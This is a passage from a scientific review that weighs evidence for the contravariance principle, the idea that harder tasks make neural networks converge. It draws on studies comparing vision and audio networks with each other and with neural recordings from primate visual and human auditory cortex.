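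Adding an objective is a cleaner case, because a network that reports both the sign and the size of a difference also does the simpler task of reporting the sign. Huang and colleagues tried this in only one task, but the result agreed with the other results.

Extra channels make a task harder by effectively duplicating it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A network with 128 units has about 43 units for each of three signals but only 4 for each of 32. The harder version crowds the network without requiring a new kind of computation. Crowding is relevant to the principle because Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by how many of a network's units the task requires. But recognising objects in photographs differs from telling a square from a circle in more than the number of things to keep track of. Widening the network in proportion to the number of channels could separate crowding from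 other effects of difficulty.

### More tasks for the same network

Giving a network several tasks also satisfies the definition, because a network that can do two tasks can do either one. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tried this with small transformers that answered geometric questions about 5,075 cities. The models received arbitrary ID numbers for the cities but never their coordinates. One task was to give the distance between two cities, and another was to give the angle formed by three.

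Park compared the models' representations of the cities with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares how two systems arrange the same inputs relative to one another. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike than single-task models, even when they had no task in common. In the deeper layers, their average CKA score levelled off at about 0.85. Copies trained from different random seeds also varied less.

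This is good evidence that additional tasks can make representations, not just dynamics, more alike, with two caveats. All the tasks depend on the same map, so a representation of that map helps with every one of them, and tasks with less in common might not have this effect. Models trained on more tasks also had more varied data. Each model trained on 42 million examples, but each task had only a million distinct ones, so a single-task model repeated its million examples 42 times, while a three-task model repeated its three million 14 times.

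Park also found that no model learned to judge whether two line segments cross when this was its only task, but models did learn it alongside any other task. By Cao and Yamins's definition, each pair of tasks is at least as hard as the single task and cannot have more solutions, yet models learned only the pairs. The number of solutions that exist may therefore be a poor guide to what networks will learn in training.

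*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to calculate properties of permutations (reorderings of a list), such as how often a number is followed by a smaller one. When each model was trained on one property, the average CKA between two models was 0.14 if their properties had a known mathematical relation and 0.09 otherwise. In a separate experiment, models trained on four properties each, with none in common, averaged between 0.27 and 0.36. Including more related properties did not consistently raise the score.

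These scores show the same trend as Park's, but they are still low, and the two experiments were not designed as a direct comparison. Meng and colleagues also kept the number of training steps fixed, so a model trained on four properties had less practice on each. The timing of their recordings may explain some of the increase, because they measured activity just before the model was told which property to calculate. At that point, a model trained on one property can already have discarded everything else about the list, while a model trained on four has to keep enough information for any of them. This is roughly how contravariance should work, since the additional tasks rule out representations that discard too much.

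### Seventy-eight vision models

In a larger comparison of existing vision models, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models that solved more tasks were more alike. They tested 78 models on 19 image-classification tasks, training a linear readout on each model's representation. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. To measure how alike two models were, they took 1,000 photographs of places, found each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in both models, and calculated the proportion of neighbours that the models shared.

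Contravariance would predict this pattern, but several other things varied along with the number of tasks solved. Of the 78 models, 49 had the same small architecture and training objective but learned from different image collections, some realistic and some synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers of various sizes, trained with several objectives. The successful models may be alike because they learned from similar photographs, and the unsuccessful ones may differ because they learned from very different images. Differences in architecture, size and objective could also contribute.

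Also, the models were tested on the 19 tasks after training, not trained on them. The comparison therefore relates similarity to general competence and does not show the effect of making the training task harder. The choice of similarity measure also matters. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, although most of the measures they later compared on the 78 models were highly correlated with one another. They use the result to support a broader argument that AI models are converging, but it cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of shared data.

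### Rats that solve one task differently

Animals provide a check on whether trained networks agree because of the task or because of how people train them. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats to listen to a 1.3-second series of pulses. Each pulse came from the left or the right and had a high or a low pitch. A sound at the start indicated whether to judge location or pitch. The rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses when judging location, and right for mostly high pulses or left for mostly low ones when judging pitch. Most rats learned the task in two to five months.

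To perform well, a rat's brain has to give a pulse's location more influence on the choice when location matters than when it does not. In a simplified version of the theory, this influence is the strength of the signal that reaches the decision-making area multiplied by how effectively the area's own activity turns that signal into a choice. The brain can therefore remove the influence by reducing either factor to 0. The full theory also separates changes in the signal that affect the choice immediately from those that affect it gradually. Under its assumptions, every solution is a mixture of these two kinds of signal change and changes in how effectively the area turns the signal into a choice.

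All the rats performed well, but they used different mixtures. As the theory predicted, differences in their neural activity correlated with differences in their behaviour. Pagan and colleagues could also engineer artificial networks across the whole range of mixtures. Standard training by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error, produced networks in only one corner of that range.

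In earlier work, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained artificial networks on a similar task and found that they shared a solution. Turner and colleagues tested such networks with new inputs and found only differences of degree. But the rats and the engineered networks show that the task permits more variety than standard training produces. The same could be true of the harder tasks that Huang and colleagues used, because all their networks learned by gradient descent.

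A defender of contravariance can reply that judging one of two features of a sound is easy compared with natural vision, so the principle would predict several solutions. Pagan and colleagues did not vary the difficulty, so their data cannot settle this. It could help to give animals an additional sub-task during training, as Huang and colleagues suggest, like the objective added for the networks, and see whether the animals' behaviour becomes more alike.

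## Whether vision models that perform better resemble primate visual cortex more

If hard tasks make networks more alike, they should also make networks more like any brain that can do the same tasks. Researchers test this by measuring how well many networks recognise objects and how well each one predicts the activity of neurons in visual cortex, and checking whether the two scores rise together. They clearly did in 2014, but among the most accurate networks of recent years the relationship is weak or absent, and one group found that it had reversed.

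### The correlation of 2014

Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories, such as faces, boats or chairs, against a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background did not help identify the object.

The researchers made the task harder by varying the objects' position, size and viewing angle. When these were fixed, a simple classifier did as well as people whether it read the activity of V4 or IT neurons, and several older computer models came close. When the objects could appear anywhere in the picture and turn by up to 180 degrees, the IT classifier still did as well as people, but the V4 classifier and all the older models did far worse. This fits the first half of the contravariance principle, since many systems could do the easy version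 and few could do the hard one.

Yamins and colleagues then generated almost 6,000 small convolutional networks with one to three layers. Each network had 57 settings, which controlled properties such as the number of layers, receptive field size and unit thresholds. The filter weights were random numbers from ranges that the settings determined. Optimizing a network meant searching for good settings, whereas later studies adjusted the weights by backpropagation.

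About a third of the networks had randomly chosen settings. Among these, recognition performance correlated with IT prediction at 0.55, so it accounted for about 30% of the variance in prediction (0.55 squared). For another third, a search program looked for settings that improved recognition, and the correlation rose to 0.78, or about 61% of the variance. For the rest, the program looked for settings that improved the prediction of IT neurons. The best networks from the recognition search predicted IT as well as these networks did, although that search used no neural data. No single setting correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as performance did, so performance was probably not just a stand-in for something like receptive-field size.

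The researchers next built a larger, four-layer network and chose its design by how well it recognised a separate set of objects. On the 5,760 test images, it matched the performance of the IT recordings. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site. Its third layer explained 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier model.

The network predicted IT neurons much better than an ideal observer, a model given the category of every image and no other information. The ideal observer still predicted them above chance, because many IT neurons respond more to some categories than to others, but it explained almost nothing in V4. It has to make the same prediction for every image in a category. If a neuron fires 10 spikes for a face seen from the front, 2 for a face in profile and none for a car, the best the ideal observer can do is predict 6 for both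 faces.

This control is needed because the principle is about how systems work inside, and some of the match could follow from correct labels alone. The observer's score measures that part. The rest of the network's score reflects differences between images of the same category, which the labels don't specify. However, the observer performs perfectly and still predicts IT poorly, so good performance does not guarantee a resemblance to the brain in every kind of system. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the match comes from performance and a brain-like architecture together, and that neither is enough alone.

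### The correlation weakens, then seems to reverse

By 2018 computer vision had moved on to much larger networks with weights trained on ImageNet. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) examined whether these networks were still becoming more like the brain, and introduced a public benchmark that scores any network against the same recordings. Across all the networks tested, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with how well a network predicted IT responses, but the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

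These two findings are compatible. If the networks range from very poor to very good, the difference between the extremes dominates the correlation, even if the good ones predict neurons about equally well. Yamins and Nayebi still write in 2026 that models that perform their task better also match neural data better. That holds over the full range of networks, but it is too strong for the best ones.

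*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used scores from the Brain-Score website to compare how well 104 networks predicted three sets of recordings from inferotemporal (IT) cortex. In all three sets, the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy predicted IT neurons less well than some less accurate networks did.

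They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Electrodes in the animals' face patches recorded responses to 14 colour photographs per monkey. The experimenters showed each photograph many times in different positions, so that a different part of it fell on the neurons' receptive fields each time. This produced a map of which parts drove the neurons. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks trained on extra data, without labels, or to resist small image changes designed to cause errors.

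The same trade-off appeared in both animals. For example, a network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%. Networks trained in the other ways showed the trade-off too. Judging from the maps, the reason may be that the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units of a highly accurate network often responded to the background.

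Linsley and colleagues also improved the predictions by training six networks on ImageNet with the additional requirement that the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer be those that people find most important. An online game had supplied maps of these parts for about 200,000 of the photographs. These "harmonized" networks predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the other 135 networks in all three recorded areas (two in one monkey and one in the other), and explained 50–60% of the variance.

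This result does not clearly support the principle, even though the extra requirement makes the task harder by Cao and Yamins's definition. The requirement comes from human data, and pushing a network towards the features that people use would probably make it more like a primate brain whether or not it made the task harder. The result is better evidence that accuracy on ImageNet does not determine how well a network matches IT cortex, since networks can recognise photographs about equally well and still differ this much in the match.

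The evidence for the reported decline is weaker than the evidence that the correlation has weakened. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that recordings from face patches could put networks trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage, because faces are not an ImageNet category. They answer that the neurons also responded to other objects, that many ImageNet photographs contain faces, and that the Brain-Score recordings show the same trend. These answers are fair, but 28 photographs are very few, even when each provides dozens or hundreds of positions.

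A more serious problem is that these studies used networks other people had trained. The most accurate networks tend to be newer and larger, and many learned from different images by different methods. Any of these differences could lower the neural score while something else raises accuracy. Isolating the effect of better performance requires training the networks under controlled conditions.

### Behaviour keeps improving when neural scores do not

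Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks, mostly on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen for their relevance to people. They used several convolutional families, a recurrent network modelled on the ventral stream, and vision transformers. They varied the size of the networks and the number of training images, from one per category to the full collection.

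They compared each network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and separately with primate behaviour. The behavioural test used 240 images and measured whether the network confused the same objects that primates confuse. All scores are relative to the best score the data allow, so 1 would be perfect.

The scores diverged as the networks received more training compute. If *C* is the compute in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the curves that best fit the results are

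neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

The neural curve cannot rise above 0.48, but the behavioural curve approaches 1. The following values come from evaluating the two formulas at different amounts of compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
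| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.09 to the neural score at the top of the table but only 0.02 at the bottom, while the behavioural score keeps rising by much more. Perfect agreement with primate behaviour is still a long way off, because an exponent of 0.06 means that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

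Behavioural scores closely followed accuracy on the training task. Neural scores rose with accuracy at first and then flattened, but did not clearly fall. This confirms that, beyond a certain point, better performance no longer makes networks more like IT cortex, but it is also a reason to doubt that better performance in itself makes them less like it.

As the networks improved, their mistakes became more like those of primates, but the activity that led to those mistakes did not become much more similar. This fits poorly with the contravariance principle, because if the task had only a few possible solutions, one would expect networks that behave more like primates to have more similar representations too.

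The plateau remained when Gokce and Schrimpf trained some networks with SimCLR, which uses no labels and instead teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph as a pair. The neural scores of these networks levelled off while their behavioural scores kept rising. Adding training images helped more than enlarging the networks did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that most extra compute should go to data, with the number of training samples growing as *C*^0.7 and the number of weights as *C*^0.3, where *C* is the amount of compute.

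But some of their results fit the principle well. Training on handwritten digits, a far easier task than ImageNet, barely improved the match with the brain, although the digit images are also much less varied, so this doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Extra training improved the match most in IT, the area closest to recognition, followed by V4, V2 and V1. We would expect this order if recognising objects constrains the last stages of the ventral stream more than the first. Simple hand-built models remain competitive in V1, and *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* found that they can match it better than deep networks do. The study compared models with brain scans of eight people who had seen 515 photographs.

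### Where the scores stand in 2026

The V4 and IT recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf used covered only 256 sites and 2,560 images, so the plateau might have been peculiar to one benchmark. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) repeated the analysis on eight datasets. Three came from electrodes in macaques. The other five came from people, recorded with either functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, or EEG and MEG, which detect electrical and magnetic signals outside the head.

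The neural scores levelled off in all eight. Average scores again rose with recognition accuracy, then became similar among the most accurate networks. Architecture made a large difference at small scales, but with enough training most architectures reached similar scores. Several well-known large models also had similar scores, despite differing greatly in size and training data. These included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels.

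These scores are closer to the noise ceiling for some recordings than for others. The next table gives the correlations that Gokce and colleagues found when they used all the available data to fit the mapping from network to brain. A correlation of 1 is the ceiling, and squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the explainable variance that the model predicts.

| Recordings | Images | Correlation, linear mapping | Approximate share of explainable variance |
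|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque electrodes (V1, V4, IT) | 22,248 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Human fMRI, natural scenes | 70,000 | 0.69 | 48% |
| Human fMRI, objects | 8,640 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Human MEG | 22,248 | 0.45 | 21% |
| Human EEG, second set | 16,740 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Human EEG, first set | 22,248 | 0.25 | 6% |

A more flexible mapping, which learns which parts of an image matter and shares most of its settings across subjects, raised the macaque score to 0.85, or about 72%. That is about half again as high as the 48.5% reported for IT cortex in 2014. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase is due to better networks, because the new one averages several areas and comes from different animals and a different, much larger set of images.

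All of these benchmarks use still pictures, but primates evolved to see a moving world. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to predict how scenes change over time achieve high linear predictivity across many visual areas, according to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026). Gokce and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that video models can do better than image models, especially in areas that respond to motion.

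Höfling and colleagues got a similar result with 47 models and fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learns by predicting the missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores in both linear predictivity and RSA. But in most brain areas, several quite different models were statistically tied with the best one. These included two versions of CLIP, which process each frame separately, and a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

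Höfling and colleagues also compared the models' scores with how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. This standard is normally easier to reach than the noise ceiling because people's brains differ. The best models matched or exceeded it on linear predictivity in almost every brain area, and the researchers consider the benchmark saturated for that measure. RSA scores were not saturated.

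### What networks share with one another and with the brain

If networks resemble each other for the same reason they resemble the brain, the features they have in common should also appear in the brain, and features found in only one network should not.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this on more than 200,000 features. They split the activity of each network layer into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images they account for. They scored each component on how well the activity of other networks predicted it, and on how well the fMRI responses of eight people to the same 872 photographs predicted it. The second score reverses the usual test, which predicts brain responses from the network.

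They did this for three sets of trained networks. The first contained 20 copies of one network with different random starting weights, the second had 19 architectures trained on ImageNet, and the third had nine copies of one architecture trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects, detecting how far an image has been rotated, or solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs.

In every set, most components were found in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A small minority appeared in nearly all the networks, and these were by far the easiest to predict from brain activity. The rank correlation between how common a component was across networks and how well brain activity predicted it was 0.61 for different starting weights, 0.65 for different architectures and 0.68 for different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because the components that account for the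 most variation tend to be both common and easy to predict. After Chen and Bonner allowed for that, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Very few components were present in the brain but found only in certain networks.

Networks could share features simply because the photographs they process have many regularities in common. Chen and Bonner therefore repeated the analysis on 20 untrained networks. These networks also shared some components, but those components were much less like the brain than the ones trained networks shared. In the later layers, the components shared by untrained networks reflected broad patterns of light and dark, while those shared by trained networks grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Training evidently produces features common to networks and brains that random filters do not.

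In RSA, a network reduced to its five or ten most widely shared components matched the brain as well as the whole network did, or slightly better. But *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that visual information is spread over thousands of dimensions of brain activity, and that people share these dimensions. RSA may be insensitive to most of them, so the RSA result doesn't show that ten features are enough to describe human vision.

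The evidence so far is correlational. Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, came closer to an experiment. They developed a method for selecting sentences and images to vary how much different models agree about which inputs are similar. They concluded that models match the brain because high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations. The method can show that agreement between models goes with agreement with brains, but it does not vary the difficulty of the models' training task, so something other than difficulty could cause the convergence.

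In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked which models have the most features in common with the rest, a question that bears more directly on contravariance. They compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. From each model's table of similarities between photographs, they extracted 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a score of zero or more. They then matched dimensions between every pair of models and calculated how consistently each dimension reappeared.

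When people looked at the photographs that scored highest on a widely shared dimension, they could usually recognise what it stood for, such as animals or food. They could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted IT activity in two macaques and human judgements of similarity, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76 across the 162 models.

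But how widely a model's dimensions were shared was almost uncorrelated with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04 across the 101 models with a known accuracy). The correlation with the number of weights was also close to zero. If greater accuracy forced models towards common solutions, which then matched the brain, more accurate models should have more widely shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues found no evidence of this, though they found strong evidence that shared dimensions match the brain better.

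This isn't a clean test of the principle, because the models learned from different images with different goals, and those differences could hide an effect of accuracy. A smaller comparison seems to fit the principle better. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those trained on simple two-dimensional properties of the image had the least. But nobody ranked these tasks by difficulty in Cao and Yamins's sense, and the networks trained to classify objects might share more with the others because so many of the 162 models also learned to classify objects.

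Whether a feature counts as shared depends on which models are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that a group of networks trained to count the red pixels in an image would all represent that count, even though it would have little to do with the brain. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks that people find useful, so the features those models share may partly reflect what engineers choose to build.

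### Why the neural scores level off

One explanation is that ImageNet is no longer the right task. The contravariance principle applies to systems that can all do the same task, and Linsley and colleagues note that the best networks now rival or outperform people at recognising objects. Suppose a primate could score at most 80% on some test. Raising the pass mark from 60% to 90% would remove the primate from the solution set, and the principle would then give no reason to expect the networks that still pass to resemble the primate's brain. The last few points of accuracy might even depend on cues that the primate does not use, such as the backgrounds in Linsley and colleagues' maps.

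If this explanation is correct, tasks closer to what primates do should raise the neural scores, even without training on neural data. The results for V-JEPA 2 and other video models suggest this, but these models also differ from image models in their data and architecture. The harmonized networks also fit the explanation, although their extra training signal came from people. Training without labels reached the same plateau as training with them, which counts against the explanation. A defender could reply that SimCLR and the DINO models also learn from still photographs, and so share much of what may be wrong with ImageNet.

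The data or the measures may instead have reached their limits. The noise ceiling corrects for random variation in the neurons' responses, but not for errors in the mapping between the network and the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted their mappings for V4 and IT to about 2,300 images at a time. A layer can have many more units than there were images, so the regression cannot determine every coefficient accurately. Even a network with exactly the right features would then score below 1.

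If this explanation is right, fitting the mapping with more data should raise a network's score even when the network itself doesn't change, and Gokce and colleagues found that it does. Adding images and responses for the mapping improved scores more than training the network further or fine-tuning it on brain recordings. When they extrapolated the trend to unlimited data, the predicted score was 1 for four of the six data sets, about 0.9 for the macaque electrodes and about 0.8 for the fMRI recordings of responses to natural scenes. Such extrapolations are uncertain, but they suggest that much of the remaining gap comes from the mapping.

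Harder tests should also separate models that now appear equal. Most recordings come from animals or people who simply look at pictures, and Fide, Muzellec and colleagues question how much this can reveal. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, they report that networks match IT cortex less well when a task relies more on the brain's feedback connections. Passive viewing may therefore overstate how closely the models resemble the cortex.

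Limits in the data cannot explain all of these results. The plateau also appeared when Gokce and colleagues used RSA and CKA, which do not require a fitted mapping. If the data were the only limit, scores should level off, but Linsley and colleagues reported a decline. The harmonized networks also did better than all the others on the same recordings, so those recordings could still be used to separate better models from worse ones.

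Cao and Yamins would least welcome the possibility that the principle fails at high performance. There might be many ways to gain the last few points of accuracy, each changing a network differently. More accurate networks should then be less like one another and less like the brain. There is little evidence for either trend. Huh and colleagues found that more competent vision models were more alike, and Mahner and colleagues found no relationship with accuracy. Gokce and colleagues take the similar scores of large models as a sign that they are converging on a common representation. That inference is weak, because two networks can each predict a different half of the variance in IT neurons.

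Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet and brain recordings together. Its average neural score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement usually carried over to recordings not used in training, so the network had not merely memorised one data set. Solutions a little closer to the brain therefore exist near the ones ordinary training finds, but they are no more accurate on ImageNet.

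The evidence fits a combination of an incomplete task and limited mappings better than a failure of the principle. But the studies of the plateau measured how much each network differs from the brain, and a failure of the principle would show up most clearly in how much the networks differ from each other. Testing for this would require comparing networks of one architecture at several levels of accuracy to see whether they become less similar to each other where their neural scores stop rising. Gokce and Schrimpf have published their 600 trained networks, so other researchers could try this without training new ones.

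## Whether the task, the training images or the architecture produces the match

The resemblance between networks and visual cortex could be real even if the difficulty of the task isn't the main reason for it. Chen and Bonner lean towards this view, attributing the features that networks share with the brain to the processing of natural images in general, not to any particular task or architecture. On this view, almost any reasonable network that learns from enough varied photographs would come to resemble visual cortex, and sorting the photographs into a thousand categories is only one way to train it.

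Comparing ready-made networks cannot show which factor produces the match, because the networks differ in too many ways at once. Studies are more informative when they change only the architecture, the training images or the objective (the quantity that training improves) and hold the other two fixed.

### Training images

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained several versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. Three versions had the same architecture, objective, length of training and number of images (10 million each). One learned from everyday photographs, such as Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. The researchers used each network to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at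 photographs.

All three networks became more like the brain as they trained, but the one trained on everyday photographs ended with the best match in most of the brain regions studied, including V1. Only the images differed between the networks, so they must have caused the difference in match.

Size mattered less. Among networks trained on 1.7 billion everyday photographs, going from 21 million weights to 1.1 billion raised the average correlation with fMRI responses from 0.096 to 0.107. For the largest network, with 7 billion weights, training raised it from 0.03 to 0.09. (These averages are low because they cover much of the cortex. The best-predicted location reached 0.45.)

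According to Höfling and colleagues, a large 2024 comparison by Colin Conwell and colleagues had similar results. Networks with very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and the variety of images a network learned from, its "visual diet", had the most consistent influence. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), an earlier paper from Conwell's group, also found that architecture made little difference, but it found clear effects of the task. It compared 72 networks with fMRI responses from 16 visual regions, and the networks trained to categorise images or to learn without labels matched the responses relatively well.

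An effect of training images on the match does not necessarily count against contravariance, because the images are part of the task. Recognising things in snapshots is a different task from recognising them in satellite pictures. Neither is harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, since a network could do either one and fail at the other. The experiment by Raugel and colleagues therefore shows that the kind of task matters, but it doesn't establish whether the task's difficulty matters.

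More varied images, however, can make the task harder. For example, reaching a given accuracy on both indoor and outdoor scenes is harder than reaching it on indoor scenes alone. If training on more varied images makes networks more like the brain, as Conwell and colleagues found, this is what the principle would predict.

### Learning without labels

For some years, labels seemed essential. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) tested 37 models and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. This was a problem for anyone who wanted to explain how the brain develops, because no infant receives a million labelled photographs.

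Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, largely removed the difficulty with contrastive learning, a family of methods that includes SimCLR. These methods train a network to represent altered versions of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones, similarly and to keep the representations of different photographs apart. The resulting networks predicted the responses of neurons in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best networks trained with labels. Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks on video from cameras worn by young children. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, these networks predicted neural responses somewhat less well, but most of the match remained.

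*A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* reports a similar result in humans. It compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained with labels and one without. The network trained without labels predicted fMRI responses equally well or slightly better in several visual areas.

If two such different objectives produce equally good matches, recognising a thousand categories cannot be the only task that leads to a brain-like network. The contravariance principle allows for other tasks. Both objectives force a network to ignore changes in position, colour and lighting while still telling different things apart, which DiCarlo and colleagues considered the central difficulty of object recognition. A defender of the principle can therefore say that the two tasks are hard in the same way.

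That reply is plausible, but Cao and Yamins's definition cannot support it. A network trained to classify may represent two photographs of the same breed of dog identically, and would then fail the contrastive task. Contrastive networks often classify poorly, even with a readout trained to classify. Neither task's set of solutions contains the other's, so the definition does not rank the tasks by difficulty. Yamins and Nayebi's count of used units could in principle rank them, once someone calculates it for both.

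The objectives that failed are equally hard to interpret. Zhuang and colleagues' contrastive networks did better than networks trained to reconstruct a picture, predict the next frame of a video, estimate depth or add colour to a grey image. Reconstruction may be easy in the sense that it has many solutions, because a network with enough units can preserve almost everything in the picture simply by copying the pixels from layer to layer. That would explain the poor match, but estimating depth is much less obviously easy. Without an independent measure of difficulty, we cannot tell whether the objectives that failed were easy.

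### Architecture and untrained networks

An untrained network shows how much of the match comes from the architecture alone. Its filters are random, but they still respond to local patterns of light and dark, and pooling makes later layers less sensitive to small shifts in the image. Regression can often combine these features to predict a neuron's responses fairly well.

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine convolutional architectures with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights. They tested each one with random weights and after training on ImageNet, using RSA to compare it with fMRI responses from 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They always weighted each network's layers to match the human data, and in some tests they also reweighted the main features within each layer.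 They estimated these fitted weights on some of the people and images and tested them on others. The table gives the average share of explainable variance in human IT cortex that the networks accounted for.

| | Layers weighted only | Features within layers also reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

Training alone added 7 percentage points and reweighting alone added 9, but together they added 36. Training evidently produced features that IT cortex also uses, but weighted them differently. A network might, for example, devote far more units to telling dog breeds apart than the brain does. The ImageNet task seems to constrain which features a network learns much more than how heavily it weights them.

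After training and reweighting, the nine architectures differed no more than individual people did, and deeper networks had no advantage. Storrs and colleagues conclude that what the architectures share, many layers of local nonlinear filters, matters more than how they differ. Their shared training could equally explain the result, since all nine networks had learned the same task from nearly the same photographs. The reweighting may also have hidden real differences, especially with only 62 images. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, found that none of 14 convolutional networks fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects, whatever the network's architecture or training.

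Convolution does not seem to be essential either. In the 2021 comparison by Conwell's group, networks without it fitted the brain about as well as those with it, and Gokce and colleagues found that the differences between architectures shrank with more training. This helps the contravariance principle, which the chess example suggested might apply only to systems of one narrow class. If training leads quite different architectures to a similar match, the class may be broad enough to include brains.

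Networks with random weights do much worse in hearing. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) shuffled the weights within each stage of 19 trained networks. This preserves the architecture and the overall distribution of weights but destroys what the network has learned. Every shuffled network predicted responses in auditory cortex less well than a standard hand-built model. The shuffled networks did predict two aspects of the responses well, but both reflected the pitch range of a sound, which is already explicit in the networks' input.

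### The number of features

Another possible cause is how many different features a network represents. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this with a quantity called effective dimensionality. They split a layer's activity into uncorrelated components with variances *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and calculated

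effective dimensionality = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)² / (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …)

Three components with equal variance give 9/3, or 3. If their variances are 10, 1 and 1, the result is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one component has most of the variance.

They applied this to 568 layers from networks with mostly similar convolutional architectures but different tasks and training images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the responses of neurons in macaque IT cortex much better. The relationship also held when they compared the same layer across different networks, when they looked only at untrained networks, and when they used RSA instead of regression. Human fMRI data showed the same pattern.

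Chance could produce such a relationship. Suppose a brain area uses 10 out of 100 possible features of natural images. A network that represents 20 of the 100, chosen at random, will include 2 of the brain's features on average, while one that represents 80 will include 8. Regression can give the other features zero weight, so the second network will predict the area far better even though its features were also chosen at random.

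Yamins and Nayebi reply that dimensionality cannot explain why successive layers match successive brain areas. Some evidence supports this. Effective dimensionality tended to rise with depth, so if higher dimensionality always improved the match, the deepest layers should predict every area best, including V1. The order of the matches also depends on training. Tuckute and colleagues found that the order disappeared when they shuffled the weights. In the untrained DINOv3 it was reversed, with the deepest layers best matching the earliest brain responses.

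But dimensionality could still explain the order if each area has its own best dimensionality, which Elmoznino and Bonner suggest only as a possibility. In curves fitted to their data, the best dimensionality is higher for V2 than for V1 and higher for IT than for V4. Layers of increasing dimensionality would then match the areas in roughly the right order. This would not explain why each area has the dimensionality it does.

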